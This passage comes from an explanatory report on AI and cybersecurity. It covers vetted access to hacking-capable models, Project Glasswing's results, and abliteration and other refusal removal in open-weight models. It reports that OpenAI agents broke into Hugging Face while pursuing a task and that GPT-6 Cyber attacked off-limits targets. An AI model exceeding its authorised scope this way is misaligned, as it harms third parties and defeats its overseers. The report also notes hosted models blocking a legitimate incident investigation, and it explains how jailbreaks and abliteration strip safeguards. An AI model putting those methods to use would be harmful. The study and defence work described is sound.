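OpenAI moved in the same direction earlier in the year. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company was shifting from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to the scheme. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes it as a framework based on identity and trust, in which filters block fewer requests from approved defenders.

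The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users a general model with the filters removed or adjusted, and OpenAI recommends it for most defenders. Daybreak Red adds the models trained for security research. Both accept individuals, who must verify their identity and declare that their work is authorised.

The newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training was a response to an incident in July, when agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes a test that surrounds a difficult assignment with easy targets that are off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked an off-limits target in 0.07% of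 runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber attacked none of these targets when it was given the instructions.

This should help the hired tester, whose agent might otherwise move on from the clinic's router to the dental practice's. It does little to stop an intruder, because the user defines the scope and can include the victim. OpenAI relies on other controls to stop intruders. It initially limited the model to a select group of Daybreak Red customers, whose automated requests must by default come from approved networks.

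Google also gave vetted defenders priority when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September, according to Riley. All three companies now give their strongest hacking help to people they have vetted, though they differ on which kinds of help require vetting.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, is the largest trial of restricted access so far. It was meant to let the organisations responsible for essential software find flaws in it before attackers had a similar model.

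Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all severities, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher.

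Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and more information about this work is public. By May the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. These results compare well with those of the firmware systems described earlier, though having source code made the task easier.

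Repairs went much more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The company said that most reports were still within the customary 90 days, and that its count probably missed some patches released without an announcement. It also admitted that it was adding to the load on already overwhelmed maintainers. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

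In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier found it odd that so few of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had a sound reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw endangers every user. But without those details, nobody outside could check the partners' results.

By November, the 90-day period no longer explained the early delays. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. The record had gained almost 12,000 findings since September, but only 15 fixes.

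The 217 recorded fixes are about 4% of the roughly 5,500 vulnerabilities that Claims Journal attributes to Anthropic's own open-source scanning up to October. That repair rate is very low, even if some fixes are missing from the record. Dividing by all 37,966 findings gives 0.6%, but that figure is misleading because many of the findings are probably still unchecked leads.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replies that only the open-source part is visible from outside, because nothing appears in Anthropic's record when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find flaws in their own products and quietly patch them. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), an independent analysis by Epoch AI, found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Other models may have contributed to the rise,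 but it is hard to reconcile with the view that Glasswing produced only unread reports.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Router owners wait longest for the benefits. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library used by billions of devices. The library has a patch, but a device with the old version stays vulnerable until its maker builds new firmware and the owner installs it.

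### Does restricted access favour large organisations?

The main objection to these programmes is that they help the defenders who need help least. Forrester argues that using Mythos requires both approval and a lot of money, and that the gap between rich and poor defenders has widened. Glasswing began with about 50 partners, mostly organisations with their own security staff. A small router maker had to wait while attackers used whatever models they could get to look for flaws.

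The model's cost is probably the smaller part of the problem. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. FirmHive needed about 17.4 million tokens to search one firmware image, so a similar search would cost roughly $140 if nearly all of them were input tokens. That is cheap for a company, but a hobbyist would not do it often.

Staff are harder to find. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the serious flaws Anthropic sent them. It explained that businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. A stronger model would help those volunteers only if it also reduced the work of checking and patching.

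Providers have tried to answer the objection. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. In October the company began offering free scans to open-source projects. But VulnCheck says the scanner leaves maintainers to check the results, and that the developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Some of the rejected reports may still have described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

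Verification creates another disadvantage for small defenders and for those in certain countries. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the Specialized tier. These precautions against misuse are sensible, but they can exclude an honest security team because of where it works.

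Access has widened considerably since April. Anthropic's Defense tier is open to individual researchers and maintainers, and the company aims to decide on applications within two days. Its target for Red Team applications is two weeks, but decisions were taking longer because of high demand. A hobbyist who wants to prove that a second-hand router is vulnerable can apply to OpenAI's Daybreak Red, but has no equivalent route at Anthropic.

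## What an uncensored model is

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can control who gets hacking help only because they run the models themselves. An uncensored model is one that someone has altered so that it rarely or never refuses, but people use the word for at least five different things. Only some of them stay under the developer's control, and only one involves new skill.

### Five things people call uncensored

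| Kind | What changed | Can the developer undo it? | Does the model gain skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken hosted model | Only the input | Yes, by blocking the jailbreak or closing the account | No |
| Abliterated model | The parameters, edited to suppress refusal | No | No, and it may lose some |
| Model further trained to comply | The parameters, through training on examples of compliance | Not if the weights are public | Usually not |
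| Model trained for security work | The parameters, through training on security tasks | Yes if it is hosted, no if the weights are public | Usually |
| Open-weight model that refused little to begin with | Nothing | No, because people keep their copies | No |

A jailbreak does not change the model itself. The hacking group that told Gemini to act as a security auditor was using the same Gemini as everyone else, and Google could close the group's accounts. Even a simple false story can make models comply with many more requests. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a trial in which 27 models, most of them open-weight, received requests for help with terrorism. The models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was to cause harm and 42% when it was to do research, though the technical content was the same.

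Abliteration and further training both produce a new copy of the model that refuses little, whatever the user writes. Abliteration is now the more common method on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which lists over 6,000 abliterated models, according to the radio station WYSU (2026). The original developer cannot reach these copies, except when a provider lets customers train a private version of a hosted model. The provider still runs that version, so it can delete it. The Combating Terrorism Center article cites a case in which a few dollars of such training removed a commercial model's safety behaviour.

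OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber is an example of a model trained for security work, and OpenAI can still withdraw it. Such training can make a model more capable as well as less likely to refuse. *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) found that suppressing refusals raised the average score on authorised security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, while training on such tasks raised it to 0.87. Security training does not always improve performance, since GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than OpenAI's general model on one of two tests of exploit building.

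Some open-weight models will help with hacking without being altered. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits even when Moonshot AI was running it. A user who wants only this kind of help and doesn't mention a victim would gain nothing by abliterating either model.

The five kinds can overlap. For example, Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a company that sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards. Z.ai cannot restore them, but the seller can still cut off a customer.

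### The idea behind abliteration

When a model reads a request, it passes large sets of numbers through many stages of calculation. These numbers, the model's internal activity, reflect such things as the topic, language and tone of the text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in all 13 open chat models they studied depended mainly on one small part of this activity, which they could separate from the rest.

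To test this, they suppressed that part, and the models answered many harmful requests that they had previously refused. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests. One model, asked how yoga benefits physical health, replied that the information could be dangerous. This second result makes it much less likely that the activity accompanies refusal without causing it.

Someone who has a model's weights can edit them to suppress its refusals permanently. The edited copy needs no special prompt, and the edit cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters.

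The edit worked better on some models than on others. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, three Qwen models complied with 7% to 10% before the edit and 78% to 84% after it. Edited Llama 2 models complied with 4% to 23% when given their developer's standard safety instructions and 61% to 80% without them.

Arditi and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for larger or later models. They also do not know what the activity they found represents, and say it could be something like "danger", with refusal as a consequence. The later paper *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds and declining because the model lacks an ability, correspond to different parts of the activity. Suppressing one part leaves others in place, which may be why some edited models still sometimes refuse.

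It is also unclear whether developers are making the edit harder. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that newer open-weight models kept more of their refusals than their predecessors did in some families but not in others. Size does not reliably protect a model either. The Combating Terrorism Center article notes that the edit gets harder as models grow and can damage them, but that someone has done it to Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. The article, written in the summer of 2026, said it was unknown whether the newest large models would resist the edit. In September, Anthropic's researchers reported that an abliterated GLM-5.3 had complied in all their attempts.

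### Willingness and knowledge

To help with an attack, a model must both answer the request and be capable of doing what the user asks. Removing refusals affects whether it answers. The Combating Terrorism Center article similarly distinguishes a model's capability, which sets the upper limit on the help it could give, from its disposition, which determines how much of that help it provides.

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Willing but Unable*. To get flawed code for training software that detects flaws, they asked models to add a common type of database vulnerability to safe programs. They used three sizes of the same open-weight coding model, each in its original and abliterated form, and ran each model on the same 70 programs three times. Automatic checkers looked for the flaw, and two of the researchers reviewed everything the checkers flagged.

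These are the results for the 20 longer programs:

| Model size (parameters) | Refused before the edit | Added the flaw before the edit | Added the flaw after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 0% | 88% |

The largest model refused every request before the edit, which made it look incapable, but nearly always succeeded afterward. The smallest model had never refused these requests, and its score fell slightly after the edit, by less than the variation between runs. When it failed, it often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the code. On the 50 shorter programs, the largest model again went from 0% to almost complete success, while the smallest stayed at about half.

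The middle model provides another check. Before the edit, it succeeded in about 81% of the cases it did not refuse. After the edit, it succeeded in 90% of all cases. The edited model therefore succeeded on the previously refused requests about as often as the original had on the others.

This is good evidence for the distinction, but the task was easy because Carleo and colleagues told the models which flaw to add and gave them the source code. All three models also came from one family and were small by current standards. Finding an unknown flaw in router firmware is far harder. This fits Forescout's 2025 tests, in which an uncensored model reported flaws that didn't exist.

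The distinction also affects how to read test scores. A model that refuses a task scores zero, just like one that cannot do it. A low score caused by refusals is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could get an open-weight model to do.

A model may continue to recognise harm after it stops refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research in which jailbroken models still internally treated a request as harmful while answering it. This suggests that recognising harm and refusing to help are partly separate processes, so a developer should not assume that an altered model will refuse a request because it recognises the harm.

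### What else the edit changes

An abliterated model would match the original on every harmless task if abliteration removed only refusals, and it nearly does on tests of general knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Suppressing refusal changed their scores by at most 2.1 percentage points, and four of the six scored slightly higher.

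Arditi and colleagues also found little change in knowledge and arithmetic, but scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model from each of the five families they studied. The test covers conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. An unedited model may do well on such questions partly because it answers them cautiously.

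The losses seem to be greater for models that reason step by step before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four of these on harmless problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning, and found they generally did worse after the edit. This matters for hacking because finding and exploiting a flaw usually takes a long chain of reasoning, whereas most knowledge tests require a single answer.

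The edit can also affect how a model makes decisions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this on two open-weight models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The original and abliterated versions received identical evidence on 60 Polish companies over 18 weeks and predicted whether each company's shares would rise or fall in the coming week, making 21,600 predictions in total. The original models refused none of the requests, so any difference between the versions had to be a side effect of the edit.

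The abliterated models predicted a rise in share prices more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). The difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell. Both abliterated models gave longer justifications and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Gemma's stated confidence fell very slightly, while Qwen's clearly rose. Neither the original nor the abliterated models predicted share prices well.

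Fafuła argues that these models were not simply worse, because they still followed the instructions almost perfectly. But the finding comes from one task in one language, and the same publisher abliterated both models without fully disclosing how, so something else in its process could have caused some of the shift. In an early run, for example, the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated settings file that garbled its instructions, and Fafuła had to discard those results and start again.

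None of these studies tested whether abliteration changes a model's decisions when it looks for software flaws. If the optimism carried over, an agent might accept more false leads and waste an attacker's time. But the attacker can test the leads, and a small loss of judgement would probably be less of a hindrance than refusals.

### The test of 21 open-weight models

The broadest test of how well refusals survive tampering is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. It covers nine ways of altering 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of these were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences.

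Eight of the nine methods trained the model further. Six of these used harmful examples. The other two used only harmless ones, to imitate a company that adapts a model for its own purposes and accidentally weakens its refusals. The ninth method disturbed the model's internal activity while it was running. None of the nine was abliteration, so the study mainly covers models further trained to comply.

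For each model and method, the team tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. It discarded any altered model whose score on a general-knowledge test had fallen by more than a tenth. Without that rule, one Qwen model's score fell from 59% to 18%. The model had probably lost much of its ability to help with harmful requests, but it still looked dangerous because it complied with them.

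The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under the most effective method. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, and the six kinds of harmful training produced average scores between 0.76 and 0.84. Harmless training also raised the scores, though much less. One of the Mistral models refused little to begin with, scoring 0.64 before any alteration.

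The five defended models did hardly better. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model with that defence had already fallen from about 45% to 18% on the knowledge test before any tampering. The team then built defended versions of three models with seven published defences, and none held up against the full set of attacks. Some helped when the attacker was limited to a short round of training with few harmful examples, but someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to accept those limits. Under those limits, and with the best settings, one defence cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07.

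University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* misleadingly calls the 21 models leading. None had more than 8 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 350 times as many. The team also ran a few tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which were about as easy to alter as the small ones. These tests covered only one or two of the methods, but together with the results for GLM-5.3, they suggest that the weakness also affects larger models.

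The harm score also measures how convincing an answer is, so a persuasive but wrong answer could score well. The score therefore does not measure hacking skill. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that teach a model to refuse. An alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by leaving it out of the training data, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gains little. This would be awkward for software security, because a model that knows nothing about vulnerabilities is little use to someone trying to fix them.

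### Refusals that are harder to remove

Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer add filters or monitor users, so any protection has to be in the weights from the start. Two recent defences aim to stop abliteration by hiding the internal activity that the edit targets.

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against abliteration developed at JPMorgan Chase. Abliteration works because harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activity in an easily found part of the model. INSEP trains the model until the activity there looks much alike for both, while training it to keep refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The refusals must then depend on another part of the model that the usual edit does not remove.

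The team tested INSEP and six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It used four versions of abliteration and a fifth attack that makes the model continue from an agreeable opening sentence. On one Qwen model, standard abliteration produced a harm score of 0.80 without a defence and 0.05 with INSEP. Under the most effective attack, INSEP reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.17. INSEP did not change the model's general knowledge, and it raised the share of harmless requests wrongly refused only slightly, from 5% to about 6%.

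A low rate of harmful answers can mean that a model is broken. Another defence almost eliminated harmful answers from a small Llama model, but the model then refused 86% of harmless requests. The team therefore combined harm, the quality of the replies and the knowledge retained into one score, where 1 is best. INSEP averaged 0.80 across the eight models, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for no defence. Its advantage varied, and on Microsoft's Phi-4 it raised the score only from 0.62 to 0.73.

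The main gap in Brugere and colleagues' tests of INSEP is further training, which they treat as a separate threat. Hossain and colleagues found that further training overcame the refusals of every model they tried, so someone who cannot abliterate a model protected by INSEP might retrain it instead. Brugere and colleagues also did not test attackers who study the protected model and adapt their edit to it, and the sample requests used in the test attacks largely overlapped with those used to train the defence. They say only that INSEP makes abliteration harder.

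*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes a different defence. It replaces the activity that signals refusal with a random substitute, or alias, and adjusts the rest of the model so that the alias still triggers refusal. The developer makes this change once, before release, without retraining the model.

On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the aliases preserved more of the refusals after abliteration and lowered scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic by less than 1.5 percentage points. On Google's Gemma 2, they undid most but not all of the edit's effect, and the model's arithmetic score fell from 56% to 34%, a drop few developers would accept. Truong tested only the original form of abliteration and lists more sophisticated attacks as an open question.

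Brugere and colleagues included refusal aliases among the six rival defences they tested. Compared with no defence, aliases improved the combined score on three models and worsened it on four. Harm was low almost everywhere, but often because the model had stopped giving sensible answers. Only 17% of a small Gemma model's replies addressed the question. The comparison may be unfair to aliases, because the team used standard settings, while Truong had searched for the best ones for each model, and because the team was promoting its own defence. Still, a developer using aliases would have to check each new model carefully for damage.

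Neither defence can protect a model whose ordinary weights are already public. Even if Z.ai protected its next release, anyone who wanted an uncensored model could still abliterate a copy of GLM-5.3.

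## Who offers uncensored models and what is known of their use

Anyone can download an uncensored model for free, usually from Hugging Face. People who lack the hardware or skill to run one can pay a service instead. Researchers can count the free models but not the people who use them. Paid services are easier to investigate, and some do not sell what they advertise.

### How many free models there are

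Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder of files with its own page. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the names, tags and descriptions of these repositories for 18 terms that suggest someone has removed a model's refusals. By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories of language models, from 1,303 accounts. These made up less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models on the site at the time.

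*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer, reports a later figure of more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. This is probably the same count as in *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) by the security company ThreatDown, which found 6,644 models under five such labels that month.

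The lower number does not mean that the supply shrank, because Sokhansanj's search used more terms, including "roleplay", which also describes models that play characters in stories. Other evidence suggests rapid growth. SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act* reports that publishing of these models roughly tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the number of abliterated models on the site grew about tenfold between 2024, when there were roughly 600, and May 2026.

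All these counts rely on what uploaders say about their own models. To test the labels, Sokhansanj gave 50 harmful requests to 20 of the altered models and to five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and refused or failed to answer the rest. The unaltered models complied with 19.2% on average, so the labels are informative.

A search for labels also misses models whose uploaders don't advertise the change. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) instead starts from known uncensored models and training data and traces other models related to them. It identified 11,598 uncensored models among 17,104. The researchers checked a random 84 and all were uncensored, so the true error rate is unlikely to be above about 4%. The list also includes an unaltered model with over 19 million downloads, a standard release from the French company Mistral that presumably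 qualified because it refused little to begin with.

### Why downloads do not count users

The number of repositories overstates the number of different models because, after one person alters a model, others often compress it to fit on ordinary computers and upload their versions separately. More than half of the repositories in Sokhansanj's count used a file format designed for home computers. The largest account held 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories and seems to belong to one person who converts models in bulk. Many of its repositories may be copies of models that also appear elsewhere in the count.

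Download totals are even harder to interpret. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads up to September 2025, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular unaltered model. The 20 leading accounts received 86% of the 43.1 million downloads. ThreatDown counted more than 22 million downloads in a single 30-day period in 2026, but SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* points out that this figure does not show how many people were involved.

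Hugging Face publishes download counts for each repository, not for each user. A tester who loaded the same model onto a new rented server every working day would add about 20 downloads a month. Someone else could download a model once, use it to run a service with a thousand customers, and add only one. Download counts also don't show whether anyone ran the model or what they asked it. Sokhansanj could not get any download figure for 837 of the repositories.

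Some people who downloaded an "uncensored" model got malware with it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face in November 2026. Five contained a hidden program that could give an intruder control of a Windows computer, and at least two were advertised as uncensored. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total before Hugging Face disabled them.

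### Hugging Face's policy and one removal

Hugging Face bans content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, last captured the policy in October 2026, when it was still dated April 2025. Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts, and it can restrict other content case by case.

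In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered other models as "unrestricted" or "abliterated", including another version of GLM-5.3. Other uploaders still marketed models specifically for attacks. One said that its model had produced working ransomware and programs that record what a victim types in tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

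The word "designed" is hard to apply here. Two people could upload the same altered model, one describing it as an unrestricted assistant and the other as a hacking tool. An intruder could do the same things with either copy. The description would be the only evidence of what each uploader designed the model for, and either could rewrite it in a minute.

A rule based on marketing would still have some effect, because an attack model without an obvious name is harder for an unskilled criminal to find. GitHub already considers how a project is marketed and configured when it enforces its ban on AI tools for making certain sexual and extremist material. But Hugging Face would have to apply the rule consistently, and the models that stayed up suggest it does not.

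A rule based on what a model can do would be too broad. Hugging Face would also have to remove the original GLM-5.3, which can build exploits, and many other models that are good at programming. The company could instead check whether someone had trained the model further on attacks, since such training can add skill and abliteration does not. However, a model for authorised testers might have had the same training.

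### Abliteration.ai

Abliteration.ai, a company in Palo Alto, California, named after the editing technique, sells access to altered open-weight models through a web page or an API. At the end of August 2026 it launched a model based on GLM-5.3, which it advertises for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, reports that the company released a cheaper model, based on a DeepSeek model, in October.

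The service will not write sexual material about children or text about self-harm, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). Customers can add further restrictions. But Wright cites a TechCrunch test in which the company's AI complied with requests for code to steal saved browser passwords and for help growing a dangerous pathogen. The test does not show that the AI's answers would have worked.

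SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* says the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. The company advertises that it keeps neither customers' requests nor the model's answers. If so, it can still close accounts but has little information for deciding which ones. Both criminals and legitimate testers with a client's confidential data may value that privacy.

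### Luciferus and Kriminal

Two other services openly market themselves to criminals. The security company Sophos found an advertisement for one of them, Luciferus, on a hacking forum in August 2026. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this and thinks, with low confidence, that the service uses a model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. Prices were $35 to $75 a month on the forum and about $22 to $47 on the service's own website.

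Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. The model returned an explanation in Russian and some source code, which Sophos did not run. Luciferus therefore seems to answer requests for malware, but nobody has shown how good the malware is.

Kriminal is on the open web, and paid access starts at $12.99 a month. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that it is a jailbreak of another company's model, although its sellers deny this. The website's code names Grok, a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the main model behind the service. When the researchers asked Kriminal what it was, it also answered that it was Grok. ThreatDown treats that answer as only suggestive, because the operators could make the service give any answer.

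Kriminal adds a standard text to each request to get Grok to ignore its safeguards. The website's code also lists Anthropic's Claude, but Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* calls this evidence weaker because the code does not show how Kriminal gets access and the service did not confirm it. The operators say they have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Nobody has verified these figures, which would amount to only about eight messages per user.

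xAI can close the accounts that Kriminal depends on. It has grounds to do so because Grok's terms forbid both jailbreaking and reselling its answers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). As of August, xAI had not said publicly whether it had closed them. Alibaba cannot stop Luciferus this way if the service really runs a copy of Qwen on its own machines.

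Criminals have misdescribed such products before. In 2025, The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* described a tool on a crime forum that also turned out to be Grok with added instructions. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* describes another criminal service, Nytheon AI, which combined several legitimate models. SecureWorld says criminal models with genuinely custom training are rare. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, because customers might not pay for a product they knew was just Grok with added instructions.

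### The case for offering them

Security workers' main argument for uncensored models is that hosted models refuse legitimate work. SC Media reports that a co-founder of Abliteration.ai wants defenders to be able to imitate attackers and work as fast as they do. Some security companies find uncensored models useful for advanced testing, while others prefer to train existing models themselves.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions by the agents. According to The Stack, hosted American models blocked the security team's attempts to investigate because their safeguards could not tell the team from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 log entries.

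This is a strong argument for having a capable open-weight model ready before an emergency, but a weaker one for uncensored models, because The Stack mentions no alteration to GLM-5.2. Running the model in-house also kept the logs from going to an outside AI provider, but any privately run model offers that benefit, whether or not it refuses requests.

Researchers have other uses for models that don't refuse. NPR quotes a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre as saying that police might use one to simulate possible attacks.

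The most far-reaching objection comes from the developer of a popular program for removing refusals, who told NPR that a very small group of companies now determines what people may ask. The developer sees AI as a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and says criminals will use it as they use other tools. The developer also argues that if only powerful organisations have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. The hosted providers' access rules give this some support, since a hobbyist with a second-hand router has fewer options than a large security company. But the argument applies to all restrictions on AI, and someone could accept it for political questions and still want a model to refuse to write ransomware.

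### What the critics say

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws but told Stokel-Walker that they are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves, but Woodward objects to offering models with the refusals already removed to everyone on a large scale. He thinks Hugging Face should discuss its policy.

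Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, believes that the possible benefits of uncensored models do not outweigh the risks, and that whoever releases such a model loses control of it (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). 商傳媒 reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, is alarmed that Abliteration.ai, a US company, can sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

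Abliteration also removes far more of a model's refusals than a security tester needs removed. The hired tester in the clinic example needs a model that will build an exploit for a router, but an abliterated one may also help plan a bombing. NPR's counterterrorism scientist also worries about the tone of the answers, because some of these models respond to such plans with cheerful encouragement, which could draw an isolated person further into them.

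Andrew Arditi, whose research on refusal was the basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He favours a middle course in which people can adapt a model to their needs without removing nearly all of its safeguards. For security work this seems better than either extreme, although a model adapted to build exploits would still help an intruder.

### What is known of real use

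Most of the evidence of how people use uncensored models comes from their own claims. NPR reports that several people on the social network X said they had made pornography with abliterated models. Someone in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State group claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a crime forum, a user who wanted help making scam calls got a recommendation for a program that removes refusals. None of these accounts shows that a crime followed.

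Security companies that watch criminal forums see plenty of interest in AI tools, but they differ on how much criminals use them. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) says that criminals are now deploying AI tools as well as discussing and selling them. Sophos' *AI in the underground* says that many of the claims have not been validated and that some criminals remain sceptical. Sophos also found sellers offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which suggests that many buyers still want mainstream models. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* reports that some criminals use uncensored models and others jailbreak legitimate ones.

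None of these accounts links an uncensored model on an attacker's own computer to a particular break-in. That is weak evidence that such break-ins are rare, because a model on someone's own computer can work without an internet connection and, as ThreatDown points out, leaves nothing to monitor or log. If an intruder used one to attack the clinic's router, the router might record the connection but not the model used to plan the attack. To find out that a model was used, investigators would probably need the intruder's computer or a server left open by mistake, like the one in the FortiGate case.

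According to 何, the developer of the refusal-removing program says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. That may be true, but the same lack of records makes it hard to test, because researchers who run a model privately leave no more trace than criminals do.

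## Whether uncensored models add to the danger

Private use leaves so few records that nobody can count the break-ins uncensored models have caused. The case against these models is instead an argument from five claims:

1. Open-weight models can now build attacks that are useful against real targets.
2. Refusals and monitoring hold back some of the attackers who try hosted models.
3. Removing a model's refusals leaves its skill intact.
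4. The attackers whom hosted controls hold back can get an uncensored model and run it.
5. Defences will not improve fast enough to cancel out the gain.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. If they are only partly true, uncensored models would add to the danger, but perhaps not by much.

### How useful the attacks are

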